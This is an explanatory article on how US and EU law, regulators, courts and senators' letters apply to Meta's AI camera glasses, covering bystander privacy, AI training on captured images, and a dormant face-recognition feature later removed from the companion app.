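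In most states, a worker's best protection against being filmed on the job may be her employer. A shop can ban the glasses and ask a wearer to leave, and a wearer who refuses is trespassing. But staff have to notice the glasses first, and a manager may not want to question every customer who wears thick frames.

### Publishing the film

If the customer posts a video of the worker, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 helps her only if the video is intimate. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish nude or sexual images of an identifiable person online without consent, including realistic fakes. For genuine images of an adult, prosecutors also have to show that:

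- the publisher knew or should have known that the person reasonably expected privacy when someone made the image
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
- the image is not a matter of public concern
- the publisher intended harm or caused it.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms such as Instagram have also had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

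The Act would cover a secret recording of sex that a wearer put online, but not the typical pickup video, in which the woman is fully dressed, even if strangers abuse her in the comments. She might have a claim under a state harassment law or, if the man used her face to advertise something, under the laws many states have against using a person's likeness commercially without permission. Otherwise she depends mainly on Instagram's rules, because free-speech law broadly protects people who film in public and publish the result.

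The Act also offers little protection against human review, because Meta does not publish a picture, at least in the ordinary sense of the word, when it passes it privately to a contractor, even if the picture shows someone naked.

### Keeping the picture to train AI

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the worker's rights over the picture on Meta's servers depend heavily on her state. Illinois has the best-known law on biometric data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue on their own, without the state, and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2021 a court approved a $650 million settlement between Facebook and Illinois users over software that suggested whom to tag in photos.

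The Illinois law treats the measurements that software takes from a photograph as biometric data, but not the photograph itself. If the assistant describes a jacket and ignores the shop worker in front of it, Meta has probably collected nothing that the law covers. In a similar case, Clayton Zellmer, who had never used Facebook, sued the company because its software had analysed his face in pictures that his friends uploaded. In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted that the Illinois law can protect people who are not a company's customers, but ruled against him because the numbers that Facebook derived from his face could not identify him. The shop worker would face the same obstacle unless Meta's software did more than detect a face in the picture.

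Texas and Washington also have separate biometric laws (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers*, 2026). Several other states give biometric data extra protection in broader laws.

About twenty states have general privacy acts, most of which let residents ask a company to delete their personal data. Whether a bystander can use this right may depend on the act's wording. Colorado's covers personal data *concerning* the consumer, and a picture of the shop worker clearly concerns her. California's covers information that a business has collected *from* the consumer. Whether Meta collected the picture "from" her is arguable, since it came from the customer's glasses, though California's definition of collecting includes observing a person's behaviour.

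Even with the better wording, she, like the café worker, doesn't know about the picture. The state acts also generally don't require a company to identify people in data that it can't reasonably connect to the person asking. Meta could answer, perhaps truthfully, that it can't tell which of its pictures show her.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the 2019 settlement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Meta's privacy slogans for the glasses, which wearers are contesting in the class actions, are an obvious candidate for an FTC deception case. But the shop worker didn't buy the glasses, and she can't sue under the FTC's statute herself.

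An unfairness claim suits her situation better. The FTC has to show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Bystanders can't avoid an AI query they don't know about. Injury would be harder to show in the worker's case, because a stored picture of a clothed woman in a shop may do her no harm. The FTC could make a much stronger argument about footage from a bathroom or bedroom.

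The agency can also make a company delete what it built with the data. In 2021 it made the photo storage company Everalbum delete facial recognition algorithms developed with its users' pictures. A deletion request from one bystander is unlikely to achieve that.

Meta is already under an FTC order. In July 2019, when the company was still called Facebook, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over personal information. One charge was that Facebook's data policy suggested users would have to turn on facial recognition, when it was on by default for tens of millions of them.

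The new order, which lasts twenty years, requires Facebook to give clear notice of its use of facial recognition and to obtain a user's express consent before using the technology in ways that go materially beyond what it told users earlier. This duty could become important if Meta adds facial recognition to the glasses, but as written it protects *users*. A shop worker with a Facebook account might benefit if Meta wanted to match her face against her profile photos. A colleague filmed beside her who has never had an account would probably get no protection.

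The order also requires Meta to conduct and document a privacy review of every new or changed product before launch. It took effect in 2020, more than a year before Ray-Ban Stories went on sale, so Meta should have records of these reviews for all its glasses. The FTC can ask to see them. The reviews may not deal seriously with bystanders, because the order is mainly about the privacy of users. If Meta broke the order, the FTC could seek fines, which it usually cannot do for a company's first deceptive claim.

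### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would have given bystanders more warning, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Senate Bill 1130, written by state senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, had passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 14 on 30 August and the Senate by 29 to 10 the next day.

The bill would have made it a crime to use a wearable device to record sound or video of people without their explicit consent in parts of a shop or office where they reasonably expect privacy. It would also have made it a crime to disable the device's light or other recording indicator. Either offence could have brought a fine of up to $1,500, a year in county jail or both. From 1 January 2028, companies could not have made or sold wearable recording devices in California without an indicator prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby.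 The bill would also have banned the sale of tools that disable indicators. Anyone who knowingly violated this ban or the indicator requirement would have faced a civil penalty of up to $2,500.

The consent rule would have changed little for the woman at the counter, since it had the same limit as the voyeurism laws. The indicator could have helped her more, because Meta's newer glasses generally show no light during an ordinary AI query. It is less clear whether the bill required an indicator for such a query. The bill defined capturing as collecting sound or video of another person and either storing it or transmitting it to someone else, and it excluded temporary processing. Meta would store the picture if the customer had left image storage on. With storage off, Meta would still receive the picture, which might count as transmitting it to someone else because California's Penal Code generally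 counts a company as a person.

But an ordinary AI query sends a still photograph, and the definition mentions only sound and video. Meta could have argued that its glasses didn't need an indicator for such a query unless they also recorded the worker's voice. Live AI sessions would have fitted the definition better.

The bill also gave bystanders no right to sue over an unlawful recording. Under its consent rule, makers and cloud services were not liable merely for supplying the device or storing the recording. The bill had no specific provision on AI training.

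The bill would have let disabled people keep using assistive technology for daily activities without asking everyone in view for consent. This exemption applied to the criminal rules on recording, but not to the requirement that makers fit an indicator. A blind wearer could have kept the assistant's help, and bystanders would still have seen or heard a signal.

Sataua writes that Newsom accepted that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response" but thought the bill defined wearable devices too broadly. He warned of "significant confusion and unintended consequences" because the definition might include certain smartwatches. He also pointed to California's existing laws on secret recording. TechNet (2026), an industry association whose members include Meta and Google, had led a coalition against the bill, objecting to new criminal and civil liabilities for using wearable devices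 in places of business.

Newsom's first objection has some basis in the bill's text. The bill covered any wearable device that can record or transmit sound or video, with exceptions for "traditional wireless headphones" and some work equipment but not for watches. It seems legislators could have fixed this fairly easily by limiting the indicator rule to devices with a camera. His point about duplication is persuasive for fitting rooms, where secret filming was already illegal. It is much weaker for the indicator, because the recording laws he cited punish people who record unlawfully and don't require manufacturers to warn anyone.

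Senator Reyes answered that her bill would have helped California respond to the technology's rapid growth, according to Austin (2026), *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*. When she introduced the bill, her office said it would hold wearable devices to consent expectations that Californians already rely on. Both houses had passed it with more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but California legislators very rarely override one, and the session has since ended. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign any new version.

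These rules would have applied to other companies as well as Meta. The bill's definition would have covered Snap's Specs and the camera glasses that Google, Samsung and others are developing. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee (2026) noted that many brands were already on sale. A company that adds a bright light or a loud shutter sound on its own may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a common rule would remove that problem. Pennsylvania legislators are considering a bill that would require visible indicators and stop devices from using biometric data to identify anyone other than the wearer. A House committee approved it in October.

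### The same shop in the European Union

A shop worker filmed in Hamburg would not have to show that she expected privacy at the counter. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable person, including an image of a recognisable face. Whoever decides why and how to use the information is its *controller*, and must have a legal basis for using it and tell the person about that use.

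The GDPR does not apply to people acting purely for personal or household reasons. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, interprets this exemption narrowly in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). The exemption normally covers a wearer who shares a video only with a friend, but not one who posts it on a public account. The company providing the service is not exempt, even when the wearer is. In an example almost identical to the shop worker's case, the EDPB says that a provider that analyses an image containing other people to answer a wearer's question may be a controller. If so, the provider has its own duties toward those people and should not rely on the wearer to inform them.

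Hamburg's data protection authority went further in a 53-page report on 10 September. It examined the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta and concluded that wearers are often controllers too, according to PPC Land (2026). It reasoned that a commuter who uses the assistant among strangers is more like someone operating a body camera than someone filming a family birthday. When AI training is on, the authority considers the wearer and Meta jointly responsible for the bystander's data. That is a heavy responsibility for a wearer who has never opened the settings menu, and Meta is far better placed to prevent the problem.

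The Hamburg authority found that Meta usually has no legal basis for training AI on bystanders, who can't consent to training they don't know about. Companies can sometimes rely instead on a *legitimate interest*, which they have to weigh against the rights of the people affected. A court in Cologne accepted that argument in 2025 for Meta's training on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults. The Hamburg authority said the glasses were different because those adults, unlike the shop worker, had accounts, had chosen to make their posts public and could object beforehand. Blind wearers may have a stronger interest in using the assistant, which could sometimes outweigh a bystander's objection, but the authority would judge that case by case.

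The worker has the right to ask Meta for a copy of her data, have it deleted if Meta has no lawful reason to keep it, object to its use and complain to a regulator without paying a lawyer. But she would have much the same problem using these rights as she would in the United States. Soares reports that in a survey by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light on the glasses as a recording signal. Under the GDPR, a company that can't identify her in its data also does not have to collect more information just to answer her request.

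European protection against AI training may also become weaker. The European Commission has proposed that the GDPR explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for training AI, with an unconditional right to object. In October the member states backed a version without that unconditional right, which would leave rules that sometimes let a company continue despite an objection. The change is not yet law, and if it passes, companies will still have to weigh their interests against those of the people in the pictures. The Hamburg authority's reasoning would remain relevant to that assessment.

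### What regulators are doing

Texas is investigating Meta over the glasses. Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced the investigation on 20 May 2026, citing the Sama workers' accounts, the recording light and reports about facial recognition, according to CBS News' *Texas AG investigates Meta over AI glasses, citing privacy concerns*. Meta said it was ready to answer his questions, and that they seemed to be based on incomplete reporting. The National Law Review reports that Paxton's office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal order for documents or answers, to find out whether the company misrepresents how it uses consumer data. Texas obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 over facial recognition on Facebook. Paxton does not appear to have announced a result in the glasses investigation.

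In February, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, asked Colorado's attorney general to investigate Meta's facial recognition plans. Its letter, EPIC (2026), doesn't show that Colorado opened an inquiry.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission normally leads cross-border EU cases involving Meta because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. In 2021, it threatened to investigate the first Ray-Ban Stories over fears that wearers could film people without their knowledge, according to ITPro's *Irish DPC threatens probe over Facebook’s Ray-Ban smart glasses*. The Commission could use the Hamburg report's legal argument, but that report is one regulator's interpretation and does not order Meta to change anything.

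It is less clear whether the Irish, British or Kenyan authorities have opened formal investigations into the current glasses. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has published guidance for connected devices. According to CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), which the French regulator compiled for the G7 countries, the office expects companies to tell users if they will use recordings to improve AI, and not to keep data merely because it might be useful later. Kenya's data protection law covers companies based in the country that process personal data there. Annotators opened the pictures in Nairobi, so the law could matter to people who have never been to Kenya.

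Dutch regulators and campaigners have acted faster. After examining six models, the Dutch Data Protection Authority advised consumers on 19 November not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now, and urged venue owners to ban them. A week later, groups including the consumer organisation Consumentenbond asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses, require changes to existing pairs and bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares reports that the court should rule by 24 December.

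## What came of the senators' earlier letter, and must Meta answer this one?

On 13 February 2026 the *New York Times*, citing internal documents, reported that Meta was developing facial recognition for its glasses and might release it that year. Meta's staff called the feature Name Tag. Markey, Wyden and Merkley wrote to Zuckerberg about it on 17 March and asked for written answers by 6 April. Meta does not appear to have published any.

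In their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), the senators quote an internal memo that recommended launching at a politically turbulent time, because the groups most likely to attack Meta would be busy with other issues. Executives may not have approved the recommendation, but the memo's author expected strong opposition and wanted to avoid it, which makes it harder for Meta to present the criticism as a misunderstanding.

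In November 2021, Meta shut down Facebook's facial recognition system, which recognised people in photos, and said it would delete more than a billion face templates, according to Biometric Update's *Senators press Meta on facial recognition plans for smart glasses*. The company said at the time that it had to weigh the technology's uses against growing concerns in society.

Besides consent and deletion, the senators asked which faces the glasses could recognise. They asked whether wearers would upload pictures of people they know, and how Meta would check that those people had agreed. They also asked whether Meta would match faces against Facebook and Instagram profiles, and whether users of those platforms could refuse. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), engineers had reportedly considered one version limited to people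 already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms and another that could identify anyone with a public account.

### How Name Tag would work

In June an independent researcher examined the Android version of the Meta AI app and found most of the system already inside it. Buchodi (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, describes these steps:

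1. An AI model finds any faces in a picture.
2. Another model crops each face and lines it up in a standard position.
3. A third model converts the face into 2,048 numbers, often called a faceprint.
4. The app compares the faceprint with those stored on the phone.
5. If one is close enough, the phone shows a "Person recognized" notification with the name. If none is, the app saves the cropped face and its faceprint in a folder called "NameTagsPending".

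Because the app scales every faceprint to the same length, it can compare two by multiplying each of the 2,048 numbers in one by the corresponding number in the other and adding up the results. Two identical faceprints score 1, and those of two different people usually score much lower. The designer has to choose the minimum score that counts as a match. If it is too low, the glasses give strangers the wrong names, and if it is too high, they fail to recognise friends.

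Errors also depend on how many faces the phone has stored. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matched two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. A wearer with 500 saved friends who passed 1,000 strangers in a day would get about five false alerts. If the software instead compared each stranger with 100 million public accounts, it would find about 1,000 false matches per stranger. Any version that searched public accounts would therefore need to be far more accurate than one that searched only for friends. The senators asked whether Meta measures its error rates for different demographic groups and publishes the results.

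Buchodi tested the system with a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault, and the phone reported that it had recognised him, but the researcher had to start the process by hand. On an ordinary account nothing appeared on the screen, and Buchodi did not see Meta send any names or faces to the phone. EFF confirmed that the code was there and called it "active", but Buchodi's word, "dormant", is more accurate because no customer could use it.

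The folder of unrecognised faces is the most worrying part for bystanders. The app has to measure a passer-by's face to work out that they are not one of the wearer's friends. It could then delete the measurements, but the code that Buchodi tested kept them, unencrypted, in a folder that remained after the phone was restarted. The folder's name, "NameTagsPending", suggests that Meta planned to attach names to these faces later, though the code doesn't show where the names would have come from.

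### Blind wearers, stalkers and federal agents

Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, later described a narrower product. In an interview reported by Social Media Today, he said blind people most often ask to know who is in the room, meaning people they already know. Veterans with brain injuries had asked for similar help with names and faces. The glasses would recognise someone the wearer had met in person, and the data would stay encrypted on the wearer's device. Bosworth said Meta was not trying to build a central database of faces.

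This would meet much of the need he described. A blind woman arriving at a meeting could learn which of her colleagues were there without asking aloud, and nobody would have to search Instagram for the others. But Bosworth did not present it as a tool only for disabled people, and said he would use it himself at parties.

His version would also leave some of the senators' questions open. The wearer could save a face when someone introduced themselves, or by telling the glasses to remember the person. The second method doesn't require the other person to agree or even to notice. A man who had approached a woman once could save her face and get an alert if she later walked past him in a crowd. He would learn less than from a search of public accounts, which might give him her name and workplace, but she would have no more say in being recognized.

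Seventy-five organisations rejected the feature in any form. In a letter of 13 April, published by the civil liberties group ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), they told Zuckerberg that opt-outs and design changes could not solve the problem. They feared that stalkers would use the feature to identify women on the street, abusive partners to track people who had left them, and opponents of abortion to identify patients outside clinics. They asked Meta to promise never to release facial recognition on any wearable device and to disclose any cases it knew of in which people had used its glasses for stalking or domestic violence.

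The organisations have a strong case against a search of public accounts, but a weaker one against a feature that recognises only a blind wearer's consenting friends. Their letter doesn't discuss blind people, and no organisation of blind people signed it. The senators did acknowledge the benefit to blind people, but didn't say whether they would accept a version designed to provide it.

Some of the danger would remain even if Meta refused to build the feature. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a commercial face-search service and identified strangers on the Boston subway. Their method took some technical skill and other companies' software. A feature supplied by Meta would let millions of wearers do the same easily, without technical skill.

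The senators' other main fear was government surveillance, and they asked whether Meta intended to share face data with police or the Department of Homeland Security. Biometric Update cites reports that immigration agents had already worn the glasses on duty in six states, sometimes while recording the public, and that Border Patrol agents had apparently used them to film protesters in Evanston, Illinois. None of these reports shows an agent using facial recognition through the glasses.

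Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, said it has no arrangement with Meta and does not authorise personal recording devices, though officers may wear sunglasses they bought themselves. If that is right, the recordings are a problem even without Name Tag. Official body cameras come with rules on when to record, how long to keep the footage and who may ask to see it. Video from an agent's own glasses goes to the agent's own phone, and a court or a protester's lawyer may never learn that it exists.

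### What became of the feature

*WIRED*, a technology magazine, reported on the hidden code on 4 June. The next day Meta released an update that removed nearly all of it. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) says that the app was on more than 50 million phones, and that Meta had added much of the system to it by January. So when the senators asked about a future product in March, many of its parts were already on people's phones. A full answer by 6 April would probably have had to mention them.

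Before the article appeared, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company could not explain how the feature would handle data because "the feature does not exist". Afterwards he called the feature "purely exploratory". Stone's first statement is defensible if a feature doesn't exist until customers can use it, but it would have misled anyone who didn't know about the code. Bosworth called *WIRED*'s reporting "incredibly misleading", but about a month later he confirmed in an interview that Meta was considering the idea.

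Meta also declined to answer ten questions from *WIRED*, including how long the app kept the faces of people it didn't recognise and whether it would ever send them to Meta's servers. The senators had asked similar questions. Meta may have answered them privately, but if those answers were clear and it was happy to defend them, it could have given *WIRED* the same ones.

The timing suggests that the press influenced the removal more than the senators did. Meta left the code in place for 80 days after their letter and took it out one day after the article. Meta did not say whether it had already planned the change. It can put the system back with another update. In *VICTORY*, EFF's article on the removal, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) say they expect Meta to try again. They also note that Meta would not say what it had done with any face data from internal tests.

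### The suit over Facebook and Instagram photos

Meta would have needed many pictures of faces to train a system like Name Tag. In September, two parents and their children, from Illinois and California, sued the company. Their central allegation, according to Kimery (2026) in *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*, is that Meta extracted biometric information from photos on Facebook and Instagram for a system intended for the glasses. The plaintiffs, who want to represent other users too, filed in a federal court in Illinois and rely on that state's biometric law and California's rules on privacy and the use of a person's likeness. *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (The News International, 2026) reports that they also object to Meta's use of photos to train its image generators, Emu and Muse Image.

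Meta called the suit meritless, saying it had not released Name Tag to consumers and had been open about using public posts to improve its AI. The Illinois law covers the collection of face measurements whether or not a product goes on sale, so not having released Name Tag helps Meta less than it may seem to. Meta's openness about public posts is a better defense for generative AI than for faceprints, because someone who knows that Meta trains on public pictures might still not expect it to measure their child's face.

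Buchodi's findings give the plaintiffs a little indirect support. The model that produces the faceprints resembles a published one called SFace, but Meta's version is more than twice the size and its faceprints contain far more numbers. Meta or a supplier must therefore have trained it on people's faces. It isn't clear from the code whose faces they used, and researchers also train such models on collections unrelated to Facebook.

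In what appears to be the same case, Meta has asked the judge to dismiss the claims. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports two of Meta's arguments. Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their particular photos, an obstacle bystanders also face in the California suits. It also argues that the Illinois law does not apply to it, because the law exempts certain financial institutions and Meta has a financial services subsidiary. If the judge accepts the second argument for the whole company, people in Illinois could lose their strongest legal protection against facial recognition in the glasses, whatever Meta did with the photos.

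### What a senator's letter can do

Any senator can write to a company and set a deadline, but no law obliges the company to reply. Yildirim describes the October letter as the launch of an inquiry. That is fair, but it was not a formal Senate investigation, because Wyden and Markey wrote as individual members.

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Senate committees and subcommittees can issue one, and each committee's rules determine whether the chair can act alone or needs a committee vote or the agreement of the other party's senior member. Wyden and Markey belong to the minority party, so neither chairs a committee. Markey would need Republican support to get a subpoena from the Commerce Committee in the current Congress, which ends in early January 2027. After that, the majority party in the new Congress will choose the chairs.

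The threat of a subpoena can be enough to get executives to testify. In October 2020 the Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chair, voted unanimously to authorise subpoenas for Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Twitter. All three agreed to appear and testified later that month.

| | Letter from individual senators | Committee subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send it | Any senator | A committee or subcommittee, under its rules |
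| Must the company respond? | No | Yes, unless it has a valid legal objection |
| If the company refuses | Bad publicity, further letters, pressure for a hearing or a new law | The Senate can ask a court to order compliance, or refer the case for prosecution |
| If the company knowingly lies | Probably not a crime under the main false-statements law, though other laws may apply | A crime, with up to five years in prison |

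Refusing to obey a subpoena can bring a fine and up to a year in jail, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also sue to enforce a subpoena. In 2016 it voted 96 to 0 to do so against the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site under investigation over sex trafficking, and a federal judge ordered him to produce the subpoenaed documents.

A false answer to the letter would probably not violate the main federal law against lying to Congress. That law makes it a crime to lie knowingly about something important, but it covers investigations only when a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress conducts them under its authority, and the two senators wrote for themselves. Lying would still be a serious risk for Meta. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a false public statement about privacy as deception and as a possible breach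 of its 2019 settlement with the company. Shareholders could sue if the statement misled them about the business.

The lawsuits also give Meta a reason to say little. If it told the senators how many intimate images its contractors had opened, lawyers for the wearers and bystanders in California would quote the figure in court. A company in that position will often send a letter that describes its safeguards and leaves out the numbers. The senators can publish the reply and point to the missing answers, but they can't make Meta provide them.

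### What Markey got from Amazon

Companies sometimes answer senators' letters with facts that nobody outside the company knew. In June 2022 Markey asked Amazon about its Ring doorbell cameras, which also film people who never agreed to it. In answers that Markey published in July, Amazon disclosed that it had given the police Ring footage 11 times that year without the owner's consent. It said each case was an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. It also said that 2,161 law enforcement agencies were using Ring's Neighbors service, through which they could ask owners for video.

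Amazon may have released the figure of eleven partly because it was small. The figure was still useful, because until then owners could only guess how often Amazon made such exceptions. The letter had less effect on Amazon's practices, and the company would not promise to make its strongest encryption the default. In January 2024, after years of criticism from many sources, Ring closed the tool that let police request footage through the Neighbors app, but in 2025 it introduced a similar one with Axon, which makes police equipment.

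Markey also objected in autumn 2025 when Amazon's Ring planned to let its cameras recognise familiar faces. Amazon released the feature that December anyway, except in Illinois and Texas, which have laws on biometric data. Those laws did more to stop the company than Markey's letter did. Similarly, Meta opened Horizon Worlds to teenagers in April 2023, weeks after Markey and Blumenthal urged it not to.

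### Meta's response to the October letter

Nobody had reported a reply from Meta to the October letter by 5 December 2026, ten days after the deadline Mangalam gives. Yildirim's article on the letter doesn't quote the company. Meta may have answered privately or asked for more time, and senators don't always publish what they receive. Companies also often miss such deadlines, so ten days without a reported reply is weak evidence of whether Meta will answer.

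If Meta replies, it can at least partly answer the question about current safeguards by citing several changes it made before the senators wrote, including the setting that stops image storage and the update that shuts off the camera when someone tampers with the light. Those changes would not show what Meta tested before the launch. On that subject, the 75 organisations cite a *New York Times* report that in January 2025 Meta curtailed its privacy teams' role in reviewing new products and shortened the time for reviews. Meta introduced several of its current models after that date, so the records of their reviews would be especially useful.

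Meta also has a newer letter to answer, which Wyden, Luján and others sent on 18 November about advertisements for "nudify" apps (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026). The letter does not mention the glasses, but someone could put a picture of a stranger secretly taken with them into such an app as easily as one taken with a phone.

The senators rely on figures from AI Forensics, an outside research group that had linked a network of 444 apps to more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms since the start of the year. Some of the apps hid their sexual features from people who opened them directly rather than through the advertisements. Meta told *WIRED* that it had found just over 3,000 advertisements connected to the same network's web domains and had already removed most of them. The methods may differ, since one count starts from the apps and the other from the domains, but a gap this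 large needs an explanation.

Here the senators asked how many of the 84,000 advertisements Meta had found before the research came out, and how many advertisements for such apps it had rejected or removed each year since 2022. Meta has until 9 December to answer.
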